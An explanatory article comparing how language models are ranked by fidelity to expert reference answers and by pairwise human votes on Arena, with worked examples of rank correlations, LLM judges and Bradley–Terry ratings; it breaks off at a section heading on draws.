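# Ranking Language Models by Expert Reference Answers and by Human Votes: What Each Measures and Why They Can Disagree

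## Two ways to rank language models

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. Developers, buyers and researchers compare models on leaderboards, which rank them by a single score. When each question has one short answer, the score is easy to compute because a program can check the model's answers against an answer key. But most of what people ask for, such as an explanation, a draft or advice, has no answer key.

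Evaluators have two main ways to score such outputs. In the first, experts write or approve a reference answer in advance, and judges rate each output's fidelity, meaning how fully and accurately it preserves the reference's content. In the second, people see two outputs from unnamed models and pick one, which records their preference. Neither fidelity nor preference is quite the same as correctness, meaning whether an output is true or solves the task, regardless of the reference answer or the votes.

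### A question and two answers

Take the question "Does p = 0.03 mean a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true?" The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no effect, for instance that a drug does nothing. Suppose that statisticians have agreed on a reference answer with three points:

1. No. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.
2. It is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed, calculated on the assumption that the null hypothesis is true.
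3. The probability that the null hypothesis is true also depends on how plausible it was before the study, so the p-value alone cannot supply it.

One model produces answer A, which contains all three points in plain text: "No. It means that if the null hypothesis were true, you would see data at least this extreme about 3% of the time. To get the chance that the null is true, you would also need to know how plausible it was beforehand."

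Answer B, from another model, is a page long, with headers, key terms in bold and a friendly summary. It gets the first and third points right. But under the header "What a p-value really means", it defines the p-value as the probability that the result arose by chance, which is the misreading it has just rejected, in different words. The definition is wrong because the calculation assumes that only chance is at work, so it can't also give the probability that this assumption is true.

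### Scoring against a reference

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) uses the first method to evaluate ten widely used models. The models answered 62 open-ended questions in six areas, ranging from mathematics and coding to safety and professional knowledge. For each question, an expert with at least five years' experience in the field drafted a reference answer. At least two more experts reviewed the draft, and the group revised it until every reviewer agreed that it contained the essential content of a good response. The target for each reference was 150 to 400 words of neutral prose, without the bullet points and headers common in chat models' answers.

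The judges were a different group of 47 volunteers with technical or professional backgrounds, including software engineers, lawyers, teachers and health workers. Each judge put all 62 questions to all ten models and saved the 620 outputs. Before rating any of these, they practised on five other questions and had to match expert ratings at least 80% of the time. They then rated the outputs from 1 to 5, with the model names removed and the reference answer alongside. A 5 meant that the output captured every key element of the reference, with minor differences of style allowed. A 3 meant that it had some correct elements but also significant omissions or inaccuracies. Irrelevant or incorrect outputs and refusals received a 1.

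The study records a rating from 1 to 5 for each rater, model and question. Aledhari and colleagues convert each rating R into a "deviation" of (5 − R)/4, so that a 5 becomes 0% and a 1 becomes 100%. They average the deviations over the 47 raters for each model and question, then over the 62 questions for each model. The model with the lowest average ranks first.

On this scale, nearly all raters should give answer A a 5, which is a deviation of 0%. Most would probably treat the definition as central and give answer B a 3, while a lenient rater might consider the error secondary and give it a 4. If 37 raters choose 3 and ten choose 4, B's deviation is (37 × 50% + 10 × 25%)/47, or about 45%. B's formatting won't raise its score if the raters follow the rubric. Because this is one of 62 questions, a gap of 45 percentage points on it adds only about 0.7 of a point to the overall gap between the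 two models.

### Scoring by votes

The best-known evaluation of the second kind is Chatbot Arena, now simply Arena. (Lowercase "arena" means any platform where users vote between the outputs of two anonymous models.) As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Chatbot Arena*, visitors type whatever prompts they like instead of choosing from a fixed list of questions. The site sends each prompt to two models and shows their outputs side by side without names. The visitor votes for one of them, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until they can pick a winner. Each such comparison is called a battle. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast once the names are visible do not count toward the ranking.

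Chiang and colleagues chose this design because they thought it would be hard to get a large crowd of strangers to apply the same grading rubric. It requires less of the judge than a five-point scale does, but it also records less information. Each judgment consists of a prompt, two outputs and one of four results. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 of these judgments from April to July 2025. Voters picked a winner in 72.5% of them and chose one of the two no-winner options in the rest.

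The platform pools the votes and fits a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that turns many pairwise votes into one strength score per language model. The leaderboard ranks models by these scores. Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*, put the total at more than 82 million votes by June 2026.

Suppose a visitor asks about p = 0.03 and gets answers A and B. They may vote for B because they like its layout and miss its mistake, or vote for A because they notice the mistake and mind it. The vote records only which model won, not which points each answer covered or why the visitor preferred one. The only judge is the person who asked, who may have asked because they did not know the answer. The two methods also weight questions differently. In the evaluation by Aledhari and colleagues, each question counts for 1/62 of the total, whereas on an arena a topic's weight depends on how often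 visitors ask about it.

### How the two methods developed

Comparison with a reference is the older method, and for years it meant counting matching words. BLEU, a 2002 score for machine translation, is essentially the share of an output's words and short word sequences that also occur in a reference translation. ROUGE, a 2004 score for summaries, is mostly the share of the reference's words and sequences that occur in the output. Both are quick to compute and repeatable, but both can miss the meaning. For example, the sentence "The p-value is the probability that the null hypothesis is true" is false, but adding "not" after the first "is" makes it true. All eleven words of the false version occur in the true one, so a score of this type would rate it as a near-perfect match.

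In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) considered such scores ineffective for open-ended questions and studied a substitute, the LLM judge, which is a language model that grades or compares outputs. In the three versions they described, the judge chooses between two outputs, scores a single output, or grades with a reference solution. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. An LLM judge can therefore stand in for a voter or, given a reference, for a rater, and knowing which role it has helps in interpreting its scores.

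Many of the same researchers, working together as LMSYS, had opened Chatbot Arena to the public in late April 2023. Its launch post, *Chatbot Arena* by Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), gave much the same reason for using votes: it is very difficult to write a program that judges the quality of an open-ended response. The first leaderboard ranked nine models on 4,700 votes, with the group's own Vicuna-13B at the top. It used Elo ratings, the chess system that adjusts players' scores slightly after each game. The group later switched to the Bradley–Terry model because it gives better statistical estimates. The platform moved to its own site in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024) and was called LMArena. It became a company in 2025 and was renamed Arena on 28 January 2026.

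### Measuring how far two rankings agree

A rank correlation partly measures how well the two methods agree. It is a number from −1 to 1 for how similarly two lists order the same models. It is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Two versions are in common use, and they are easiest to follow in an invented example with five models.

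| Model | Rank by fidelity | Rank by votes | Difference d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| W | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| Y | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman's rho (ρ) uses the difference d between each model's two ranks. For n models without ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)). The squared differences here add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

Kendall's tau (τ) uses pairs of models instead. Five models make ten pairs. The two lists order seven of these the same way and three in opposite ways (V and W, X and Y, X and Z). Tau is the number of matching pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total, so τ = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. Kendall's distance, (1 − τ)/2, is the share of reversed pairs, here 0.3. It is the easiest of the three to put into words because it is the chance, here 30%, that the leaderboards disagree about which of two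 randomly chosen models is better.

Rho and tau can differ because rho squares the differences in rank, so one large move lowers it more than several small ones. Suppose the votes had put W first, X second, Y third, V fourth and Z fifth. Three pairs are again reversed, so τ is still 0.4. But V has dropped three places, which raises the sum of the squared differences to 12 and lowers ρ from 0.6 to 0.4.

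The same thing happens with real data. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compares how various LLM judges rank models with how human voters rank them. On hard prompts, one panel of judges reaches a ρ of 0.92 and a τ of 0.76. That τ means the panel reversed about one pair of models in eight, which is more disagreement than the ρ might suggest. In the same comparison, an ensemble is closer to the voters than Gemini 1.5 Pro on τ (0.832 to 0.821) but further from them on ρ (0.947 to 0.949). Comparing a ρ from one study with a τ from another therefore makes little sense. Rankings with ties need an adjusted version of τ, called τ-b, which *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses alongside ρ.

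Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, and 29 of those have a τ of 0.4 or more with any given ranking. Two unrelated rankings of five models would therefore be at least as similar as the ones in the table about a quarter of the time.

### One quantity or two?

If two leaderboards rank 30% of model pairs in opposite order, the two methods could be measuring the same thing with different noise, or they could be measuring different things.

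The rankings are noisy, since raters differ in how lenient they are and some votes are close to coin flips. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 prompts in the Arena data that consisted only of a greeting such as "hi there". The outputs often barely differed, but voters still picked a winner 79% of the time. If such noise fully explained the disagreement between the two lists, more raters, questions and votes would bring them together, and the last pairs of models still ranked in opposite orders would be nearly equal in quality.

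If fidelity and preference are separate quantities, more data will not make the two rankings agree. When most people prefer B to A, more votes will only make B's lead more certain, while the reference-based score will still favour A. Aledhari and colleagues take this view and call the two "distinct constructs". Zheng and colleagues noticed something similar in 2023, when they compared LLaMA-13B, which had no training for conversation, with Vicuna-13B, the version they had trained on chats. LLaMA-13B was competitive on conventional benchmarks, but people often did not prefer its answers to open-ended questions. However, those benchmarks consisted largely of questions with short, checkable answers, so the comparison changed the kind of question as well as the kind of judge.

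That problem affects most comparisons between published leaderboards. Chiang and colleagues classify evaluations by whether the questions come from a fixed set or are newly submitted by users, and by whether scores are based on known answers or human preference. Arena and the evaluation by Aledhari and colleagues differ in both respects. A model could rank high on one and low on the other simply because Arena's visitors ask about different things, even if every voter cared only about fidelity. Determining whether the questions or the scoring method caused a disagreement requires applying both methods to the same outputs for the same questions. Aledhari and colleagues did not do this, but they call for a comparison on identical question sets.

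## What fidelity to an expert reference measures

Fidelity is a relation between two texts: an output and a reference answer to the same question. To define it exactly, split the reference into n points, give each point a weight w for its importance, and let s be the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the output preserves that point. Fidelity is then a weighted average:

F = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

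If the definition of the p-value carries half the weight in the three-point reference on p = 0.03 and the other two points carry a quarter each, Answer A scores F = 1 because it preserves all three points. Answer B, the long and well-formatted one, preserves two points but gets the definition wrong, so it scores F = 0.5. That corresponds to a 3 on the five-point scale of Aledhari and colleagues. Their raters judged each output as a whole rather than adding up weighted points, so each rater chose the weights, probably without noticing.

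The formula leaves out wording, layout, length and anything the output adds to the reference, whether true or false. The method's purpose is to exclude style, but some of its difficulties arise because it also excludes additions.

### Quantities that resemble fidelity

Several other scores also compare an output with some standard, and papers do not always keep them apart.

| Quantity | Standard of comparison | Result for answer B |
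|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The content of the reference answer | Middling, because the definition is wrong |
| Correctness | The facts, or success at the task | Partly wrong, whatever the reference says |
| Textual similarity | The wording of the reference answer | Possibly high, because B uses the same vocabulary |
| Faithfulness | A source document supplied with the prompt | Undefined, because the prompt had no document |
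| Rubric score | A list of separate criteria | Depends on the list |

Fidelity and correctness coincide only when the reference is true, complete and the only good answer. Textual similarity can differ from both. A similarity score can be too high, as in the example of the missing "not", or too low, as when an output paraphrases the reference but keeps every point.

Faithfulness matters when the prompt includes material that the output has to respect, such as an article to summarise. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that retrieved three passages about building costs and then told the user that the passages did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. An LLM judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the same judge also had the passages, it pointed to the one that gave a price range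 per square foot. Faithfulness does not guarantee correctness, because the source itself can be wrong.

A rubric breaks the judgment into separate criteria and gives each a number of points. If its author takes the criteria from a reference answer, the rubric score is close to F, but the weights are written down instead of left to each rater. Unlike a single reference answer, a rubric can also award points for something that different answers may supply in different ways ("gives an example of a further fact needed to estimate the probability") and deduct points for a harmful statement.

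"Reference" can also mean the output of a fixed model used for comparison. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) examines "reference-based" evaluators, in which an LLM judge compares each output with the fixed model's and picks the better one. Nobody has approved the fixed model's output as correct, so the resulting win rate measures preference.

### Hard cases

Suppose a model answers the p-value question like this: "No. Imagine testing 1,000 drugs of which only 10 work. About 30 of the 990 useless ones will give p ≤ 0.03 by chance, so most of the drugs that reach this level don't work." The reply is correct, arguably more convincing than the reference, and shows why prior plausibility matters. But it only hints at the definition of a p-value, so a strict rater would mark it down. The more a reference emphasises its reasoning over its conclusion, the more a fidelity score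 penalises a correct answer that reasons differently.

True additions are easier to handle, at least in principle. Under the grading guidelines in *Judging the Judges* (2024), annotators should accept "December 20, in Paris" when the reference is "December 20", as long as the extra information is not incorrect, and reject "December" as underspecified. This condition makes the grade depend on correctness as well as agreement with the reference, because the reference does not mention a place and the annotator has to know or look up whether Paris is right. A rater who relied on the reference alone could give full marks to an output that preserved every point and then added a falsehood.

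How strictly a grader treats incomplete answers can change a model's score considerably. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an LLM judge and human raters both marked GPT-4o's answers to questions about legislation, using official answers as references. They agreed on 88.3% of the answers. In nearly all the other cases, the judge rejected an answer that the humans accepted, for example one that was consistent with the facts but left something out. The humans accepted 72.0% of the answers and the judge 62.1%, so the judge's greater strictness lowered the model's score by about ten percentage points.

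Many questions have several good answers that barely overlap. If a reference on buying a used car covers mileage, service history and rust, an output about insurance, running costs and resale value may help the buyer just as much and still score close to zero against it. Kumar and colleagues measured this effect by having an LLM judge flag erroneous sentences in news summaries that human annotators had already checked. They scored the judge by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of erroneous sentences flagged and the share of correct sentences left alone, where 0.5 is chance. Given the news article, the judge scored 0.769. Given a human-written reference summary instead, it scored 0.552, slightly worse than the 0.565 it scored with neither. With both, it scored only 0.618, because it flagged 70% of the correct sentences, up from 31% with the article alone. The reference summary was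 good, but it did not contain everything that a different good summary might include.

Finally, the reference may be wrong. MT-Bench (Zheng and colleagues, 2023), a set of questions for LLM judges, includes reference answers generated by GPT-4 for its mathematics and reasoning questions. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the references for 40 of these questions and found that 15 had a wrong final answer or invalid reasoning. An output that corrects such a mistake loses fidelity to the reference. A correct reference can also go out of date after experts have checked it. For example, a reference that names the current holder of an office will eventually penalise models that name the successor.

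### One reference or several

One way to fix this is to write several reference answers, r₁ to rₘ, for each question and score each output against the one it matches best, which gives the maximum of F(r₁), …, F(rₘ). If a second reference for the p-value question used the drug-testing example, the reply above would score close to 1. Averaging the scores would defeat the purpose, because an output that matched one reference perfectly would still lose points for differing from the others.

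Using several references fixes the problem of alternative routes and helps with questions that have a handful of good answers. It helps much less with a request such as "write a poem about tacos", where no practical number of examples could cover the range of good responses. It also doesn't protect against a misconception that all the experts share, or against all the references going out of date at once. If an output's score is its maximum across the references, one wrong reference is enough to give full marks to any output that repeats its error.

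Aledhari and colleagues use a review procedure that ends in a single agreed text. This addresses disagreement about what a good response must contain, but it provides no alternative reference answers for models that organise the content differently.

*Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) examines how much the choice of reference can matter. It uses a dataset of customer-service texts in six languages in which annotators had marked personal information such as names and phone numbers. For 2,628 of the texts, the dataset kept labels from two annotators, the official answer key, and a second key that an expert reviewer had made from scratch. The paper compares the two annotators by scoring each against both keys on a scale from 0 to 100.

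| | Official key | Expert reviewer's key |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 91.62 | 86.67 |
| Annotator B | 88.79 | 86.79 |

Annotator A leads by almost three points under the official key and is level with B under the reviewer's. The official key was partly a copy of A's work, because the pipeline nearly always kept A's labels when the annotators disagreed and nobody adjudicated. This comparison was between people marking stretches of text, so the size of the effect may not carry over to models answering open questions, but the mechanism probably does. If a model drafts the reference answers, its own outputs have an advantage unrelated to their quality, even if experts approve the drafts afterwards.

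### Counting words and comparing embeddings

A person or a program has to judge how much of the reference an output preserves. The methods that need the least computation count shared words, as ROUGE does. Embedding methods convert each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then measure how close the two lists are.

*HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods with LLM judges on 438 instructions in 11 categories. Each instruction had a human-written response and outputs from four models, and the researchers paired each model's output with one from a fixed fifth model. Four annotators voted on each of the 1,752 pairs without seeing the human-written response. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method agreed with the majority of three annotators. "Closed questions" are questions about a supplied passage.

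| Method | All tasks | Closed questions | Brainstorming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.2 | 41.1 | 46.3 |
| ROUGE | 60.3 | 70.3 | 52.4 |
| Embeddings | 62.5 | 68.8 | 48.4 |
| Llama 70B judge, no reference | 66.2 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| Llama 70B judge, human-written reference | 67.9 | 73.0 | 62.5 |
| The fourth annotator | 67.0 | 71.9 | 62.6 |

On closed questions, ROUGE, a word-overlap metric from 2004, agrees with human annotators more often than a 70-billion-parameter judge that has no reference. Giving the judge a reference raises its agreement by eight points. On brainstorming, ROUGE and embeddings do little better than guessing, and the reference makes the judge slightly worse. Averaged over all tasks, the reference adds 1.7 points. That gain is small, but the annotators agreed with one another only two thirds of the time, which left little room for a larger one.

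Lyu and colleagues measured agreement with human preference, so their results do not show which method best tracks fidelity or correctness. Krumdick and colleagues provide clearer evidence on correctness. They tested whether each method could pick the correct output from a pair, and the weakest LLM judge with a human-written reference beat every word-overlap and embedding method they tried.

### Human raters

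Experts can judge an answer by its meaning rather than its wording, but they disagree about how much each part of an answer should count. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners gave the same answer to a Thai bar-exam question 1, 7 and 8 points. The answer reached an acceptable conclusion but didn't cite the provision that decided the case, an omission that the examiner who gave it 1 point considered nearly fatal. More careful reading would not have resolved the disagreement, because the examiners differed on how much the missing citation mattered. Three LLM judges gave the same answer 5.5, 5.5 and 6. This is one example from a set of 15 answers, so it doesn't show how common such disagreements are.

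Agreement is higher when the question has a definite answer and the grading rule is simple, but it is still far from complete. Krumdick and colleagues had financial professionals write 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each, and tried to make every question unambiguous. The professionals then marked models' outputs as correct or incorrect, with instructions to reject an output if any part was wrong. Across these questions and the 40 from MT-Bench, all three annotations agreed on 54% of the outputs. The researchers excluded another 14% because the annotators reached no consensus or were mostly unsure.

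Human rating is also slow, and this is the main reason why most evaluators now give the job to an LLM judge.

### What a reference adds to an LLM judge

Without a reference, a judge can use only its own knowledge to decide whether an output is correct. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models this for questions with a single right answer. The judge solves the question itself and accepts the output if the two answers match. Suppose there are k possible answers, the judge finds the right one with probability c, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other k − 1. It then accepts a correct output with probability c and a wrong one with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). With four possible answers and c = 0.7, those probabilities are 70% and 10%. With c = 0.25, both are 25%, so the verdict gives no information about whether the output is correct.

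In this model, the judge and the system under evaluation make unrelated mistakes. Reality is probably worse, because language models often make the same ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) includes a test on HealthBench, a set of health questions with grading criteria written by physicians. On the 92 items that one judge got wrong, three other judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if errors were independent. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as correct.

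That would help explain a finding in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026). In experiments covering three languages, judges tended to accept incorrect answers when they had no reference. Adding one reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and where human annotations were available, the reversals generally moved toward the human judgment. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports similar generosity on rating scales, where judges rating single outputs without a reference cluster their ratings near the top and change them from one run to the next.

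The most informative experiment on this is the one by Krumdick and colleagues, because they knew which questions each judge could answer. Six models answered the 200 questions, and experts marked the results. Five of the six then acted as judges under three conditions: with no reference, with a reference that the judge had written itself, and with one written by a human. The researchers measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. These are the results for GPT-4o, the best performer on the finance questions, where it answered 68.1% correctly:

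| Task | Could GPT-4o answer the question? | No reference | Its own reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the correct output of two | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Pick the correct output of two | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Grade a single output | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Grade a single output | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

A human-written reference helped GPT-4o somewhat as a judge on questions it could answer itself, and turned it from a nearly useless judge into a good one on questions it could not. Having GPT-4o write its own reference first did not help on the questions it could not answer, and it made pairwise judgments worse, presumably because GPT-4o was then judging against its own mistake. The other four judges showed much the same pattern. A small model with a human-written reference could outperform GPT-4o without one.

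The researchers tested whether references helped because humans wrote them or because they were correct. They took the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and used its answers as references. Averaged over the five judges, κ was 0.61 with these references, compared with 0.69 for human-written references and 0.46 for none. Most of the benefit therefore comes from someone having checked the reference. However, a model judges its own outputs more leniently when its own answers are the references.

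These judges date from 2024. A stronger judge can answer more questions unaided, but references remain useful for smaller judges. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tests 14 "decision models", which are cheap, fast substitutes for LLM judges, on JudgeBench, a collection of output pairs in which one output of each pair is objectively correct. With a reference, eleven of the models reached accuracies between 90.3% and 93.4%, statistically indistinguishable from that of Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus.

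### When the judge and the reference disagree

A judge can measure fidelity only if it follows the reference even where it would have answered differently. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving 13 judges a false reference for each question from four sets of short factual questions. For example, they replaced the name of the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with that of an unrelated person. The judges had to say whether an answer was correct according to the reference, so they should have accepted the answer that repeated the false name and rejected the one that named Buffon.

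Many judges did not follow the reference when it was false. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% when the researchers swapped in random answers of the same type. A judge that ignored the swapped references would have scored close to zero, and one that rejected every answer would have scored 50%, so GPT-4o evidently came close to rejecting every answer. The breakdown by type of answer supports this, since the judges' most common failure was to reject answers that matched the false reference.

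Lee and colleagues trace the problem to the judges' own knowledge. The drop in accuracy almost disappeared when the replacement matched what the judge already believed. It was also smaller for facts that change quickly, where a model's beliefs are likely to be weaker. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2.

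The researchers conclude that the weakness persists in larger models, which is true of the older model families they compared, but the newer models they tested did much better. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets. Among the open models, a version of Qwen-3-30B trained to reason before answering lost 13.8 points on SciQ, while the ordinary version of the same size lost 49.3. Developers seem to have largely fixed the failure in the best models, but older or smaller judges, which people may use to save money, may still have it.

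Other experiments have found the opposite problem, that judges can follow a reference even when it is wrong. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), judges given a deliberately false solution marked down students whose correct answers differed from it. On one subset of the answers, the average error rose from 0.04–0.12 of the available marks to 0.29–0.60. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested four judges that check the values an AI system passes to software tools. On two of the benchmarks, changing one value in the reference text made all four judges 15 to 57 percentage points less likely to accept the correct value.

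The two sets of results are compatible if the effect of a false reference depends on how believable it is. A random name makes the question nonsensical, whereas a physics solution with an error looks like any other solution. When Lee and colleagues used plausible replacements, GPT-4o lost only 22.0 points on SciQ. When Krumdick and colleagues introduced errors into good references but kept the style, the judges' agreement with the experts fell to a κ of 0.21, well below the 0.46 they achieved with no reference. Judges noticed the error and overruled the reference in only a few cases.

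A judge that overrules its reference measures correctness better but fidelity worse. Experts seldom write nonsense, so the errors in their references are more likely to be plausible ones. A modern judge will probably follow a plausible error, which then affects every model's score. Such errors may affect the ranking less than the scores. On structured physics problems, the rank correlation between Gemini's marks and human marks fell only from 0.845 when Gemini was given no solution to 0.744 when it was given a false one.

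### Rubrics and checks on the judge

When a question has no single right answer, splitting the judgment into criteria seems to work better than supplying a reference answer. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, 11 of the 14 decision models were less accurate with a reference than with a checklist on RewardBench 2, where many questions have no single checkable answer. One of those models was 50% accurate on following precise instructions with the checklist and 28% with the reference.

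Expert examinations fall in between, because the examiners have a solution in mind but accept different ways of arguing for it. For example, *GPBam* (2026) is a benchmark of German public-law exam cases for which models write complete legal essays. Three LLM judges from different developers read each case, its reference solution and the essay, and the essay receives the median of their scores. The judges also score three control texts for each case. One is the reference solution itself, which should score near the top. The others are the reference solution to a different case and a text that only repeats the facts. A judge that gave a high score to the solution for the wrong case would be rewarding legal style instead of content, so this control separates fidelity from one of its most likely confounders.

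*L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, includes a similar check, in which judges grade the experts' reference answers. The best combination of judge and prompt included a reference answer and agreed with human raters on 91.1% of responses (κ = 0.746). Prompts without a reference did almost as well, and prompts that combined a reference with step-by-step reasoning did worse.

Using the median of three judges limits the influence of an unusually harsh or lenient judge. It protects less against mistakes, because the judges tend to make the same ones. In one comparison in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the median of three LLM judges never beat the most accurate single judge, and on a set of essays it trailed by 12.8 points.

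### How to read a fidelity score

A model's fidelity score does not depend on the other models in the ranking. If its average deviation from the references is 20%, it stays at 20% when a stronger model is added. A fixed answer key also makes the score depend less on the grader. In *MIMEO*, Kassis (2026) had four LLM judges grade answers by AI systems that imitate named experts. On 20 factual questions with a written key, the judges gave one system 17, 16, 16 and 15 points. When they chose the better of two pieces of advice without a key, a different system's share of the votes ranged from 17% to 61% depending on the judge.

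However, the reference is the zero point of the scale, so nothing can score better than a perfect match. An output that is clearer, more complete or more up to date than the experts' text can score no better than a faithful paraphrase. This limitation grows as models improve. When Lyu and colleagues had LLM judges compare models' outputs with the human-written responses, every judge strongly favoured the models. Some of that preference may be bias toward machine-written text, but even if the models' outputs were better, a fidelity score could not show it.

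The average also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose model V deviates from the references by 10% on coding questions and 30% on legal ones, while model W deviates by 20% on both. If half the questions are about coding and half about law, the two models tie at 20%. If two thirds are about coding, V's average falls to about 17% and V ranks first. If two thirds are about law, V's average rises to about 23% and W ranks first.

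## What an arena rating measures

An arena rating has no fixed zero point like the reference answer used for a fidelity score, because each vote compares two outputs only with each other. The two outputs may both be excellent or both be wrong.

Voters also apply their own standards. One person may vote for the code that runs, another for the shorter answer or the friendlier one. The vote covers the whole conversation, so after a long chat it may reflect something one model did several turns earlier.

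### From votes to rating points

The Bradley–Terry model gives each language model i a strength, written ξᵢ (the Greek letter xi), and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ξᵢ − ξⱼ)))

Equal strengths give a 50% chance of winning, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The equation is simpler in terms of the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds of winning: ln(P/(1 − P)) = ξᵢ − ξⱼ. Differences in logits add up, so if model K is 0.5 above model L, and L is 0.5 above model M, then K must be 1 above M.

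The platform estimates the strengths by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the actual votes most probable. To do this, it maximises the sum of wᵢⱼ × ln P(i beats j) over all ordered pairs of models, where wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j. At the maximum, each model's predicted total number of wins equals its actual total. Adding the same constant to every strength doesn't change the predictions, so Chiang and colleagues set one model's strength to zero and measure the others relative to it.

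Leaderboards usually convert logits to the scale used in chess. On that scale, a model D points ahead of another beats it with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), so one logit equals 400/ln 10, or about 174, points.

| Gap in points | Odds of winning | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 to 1 | 51% |
| 25 | 1.15 to 1 | 54% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

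On the Text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came eighth with 1,502. With a gap of 25 points, the leader should win only about 54% of their battles. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points, should beat the leader in about 22% of theirs. (Arena's regression also includes style control, which estimates strengths with length and formatting held equal.)

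### A worked example

Suppose voters judge 100 battles between each pair of three models, K, L and M. K beats L 60–40, L beats M 60–40, and K beats M 75–25. In total, K has 135 wins, L has 100 and M has 65.

These results are symmetrical, so L's strength must lie halfway between K's and M's, at some distance d from each. K's predicted wins are then 100/(1 + e^(−d)) against L plus 100/(1 + e^(−2d)) against M, and the total must be 135. The total is 128.9 when d = 0.4 and 141.4 when d = 0.6, and it reaches 135 at d ≈ 0.494, or 86 rating points. If L's rating is set at 1,000, K's is 1,086 and M's is 914.

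| Battles | Actual wins | Wins predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| K against L | 60 | 62.1 |
| L against M | 60 | 62.1 |
| K against M | 75 | 72.9 |

The fit matches the totals but not the results of individual pairs. If K beats L at odds of 1.5 to 1 and L beats M at the same odds, the formula requires K to beat M at 2.25 to 1, or 69 wins out of 100. K won 75, so the fit sets the odds for the first two pairs above 1.5 to 1 and predicts fewer than 75 wins for the third. Arena does the same kind of calculation for hundreds of models, using an open-source package.

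Individual battles are hard to predict even when the ratings fit the votes well. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Bradley–Terry ratings to predict Arena battles in chronological order. Among battles with a winner, the predictions were correct 61% of the time for text, 65% for models that search the web and 70% for models that handle images.

### Uncertainty in the ranks

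Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard, though developers may test several unreleased variants first. If none of those 1,000 votes were ties and the model won about half of them, its win rate would have a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which corresponds to an interval about 43 rating points wide. That is wider than the 34-point gap between first and fifteenth place on the November leaderboard.

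Arena therefore publishes a "rank spread" next to each rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire confidence interval lies above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of its own. Arena regards two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap.

Models also differ in how many battles they have been in. University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a comparison of ranking systems in which Bradley–Terry was accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across models, and could make a new model look stronger than it was. Glicko, a system used in e-sports that also tracks the uncertainty of each rating, gave the most consistent results. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the platform improved its own correction in July 2026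 by weighting each battle in inverse proportion to how often battles of its kind occur. This stops the most frequent pairings from dominating the fit, but it can't make up for missing votes on a new model, and Arena reports that it widened the confidence intervals.

### Draws and "both are bad"

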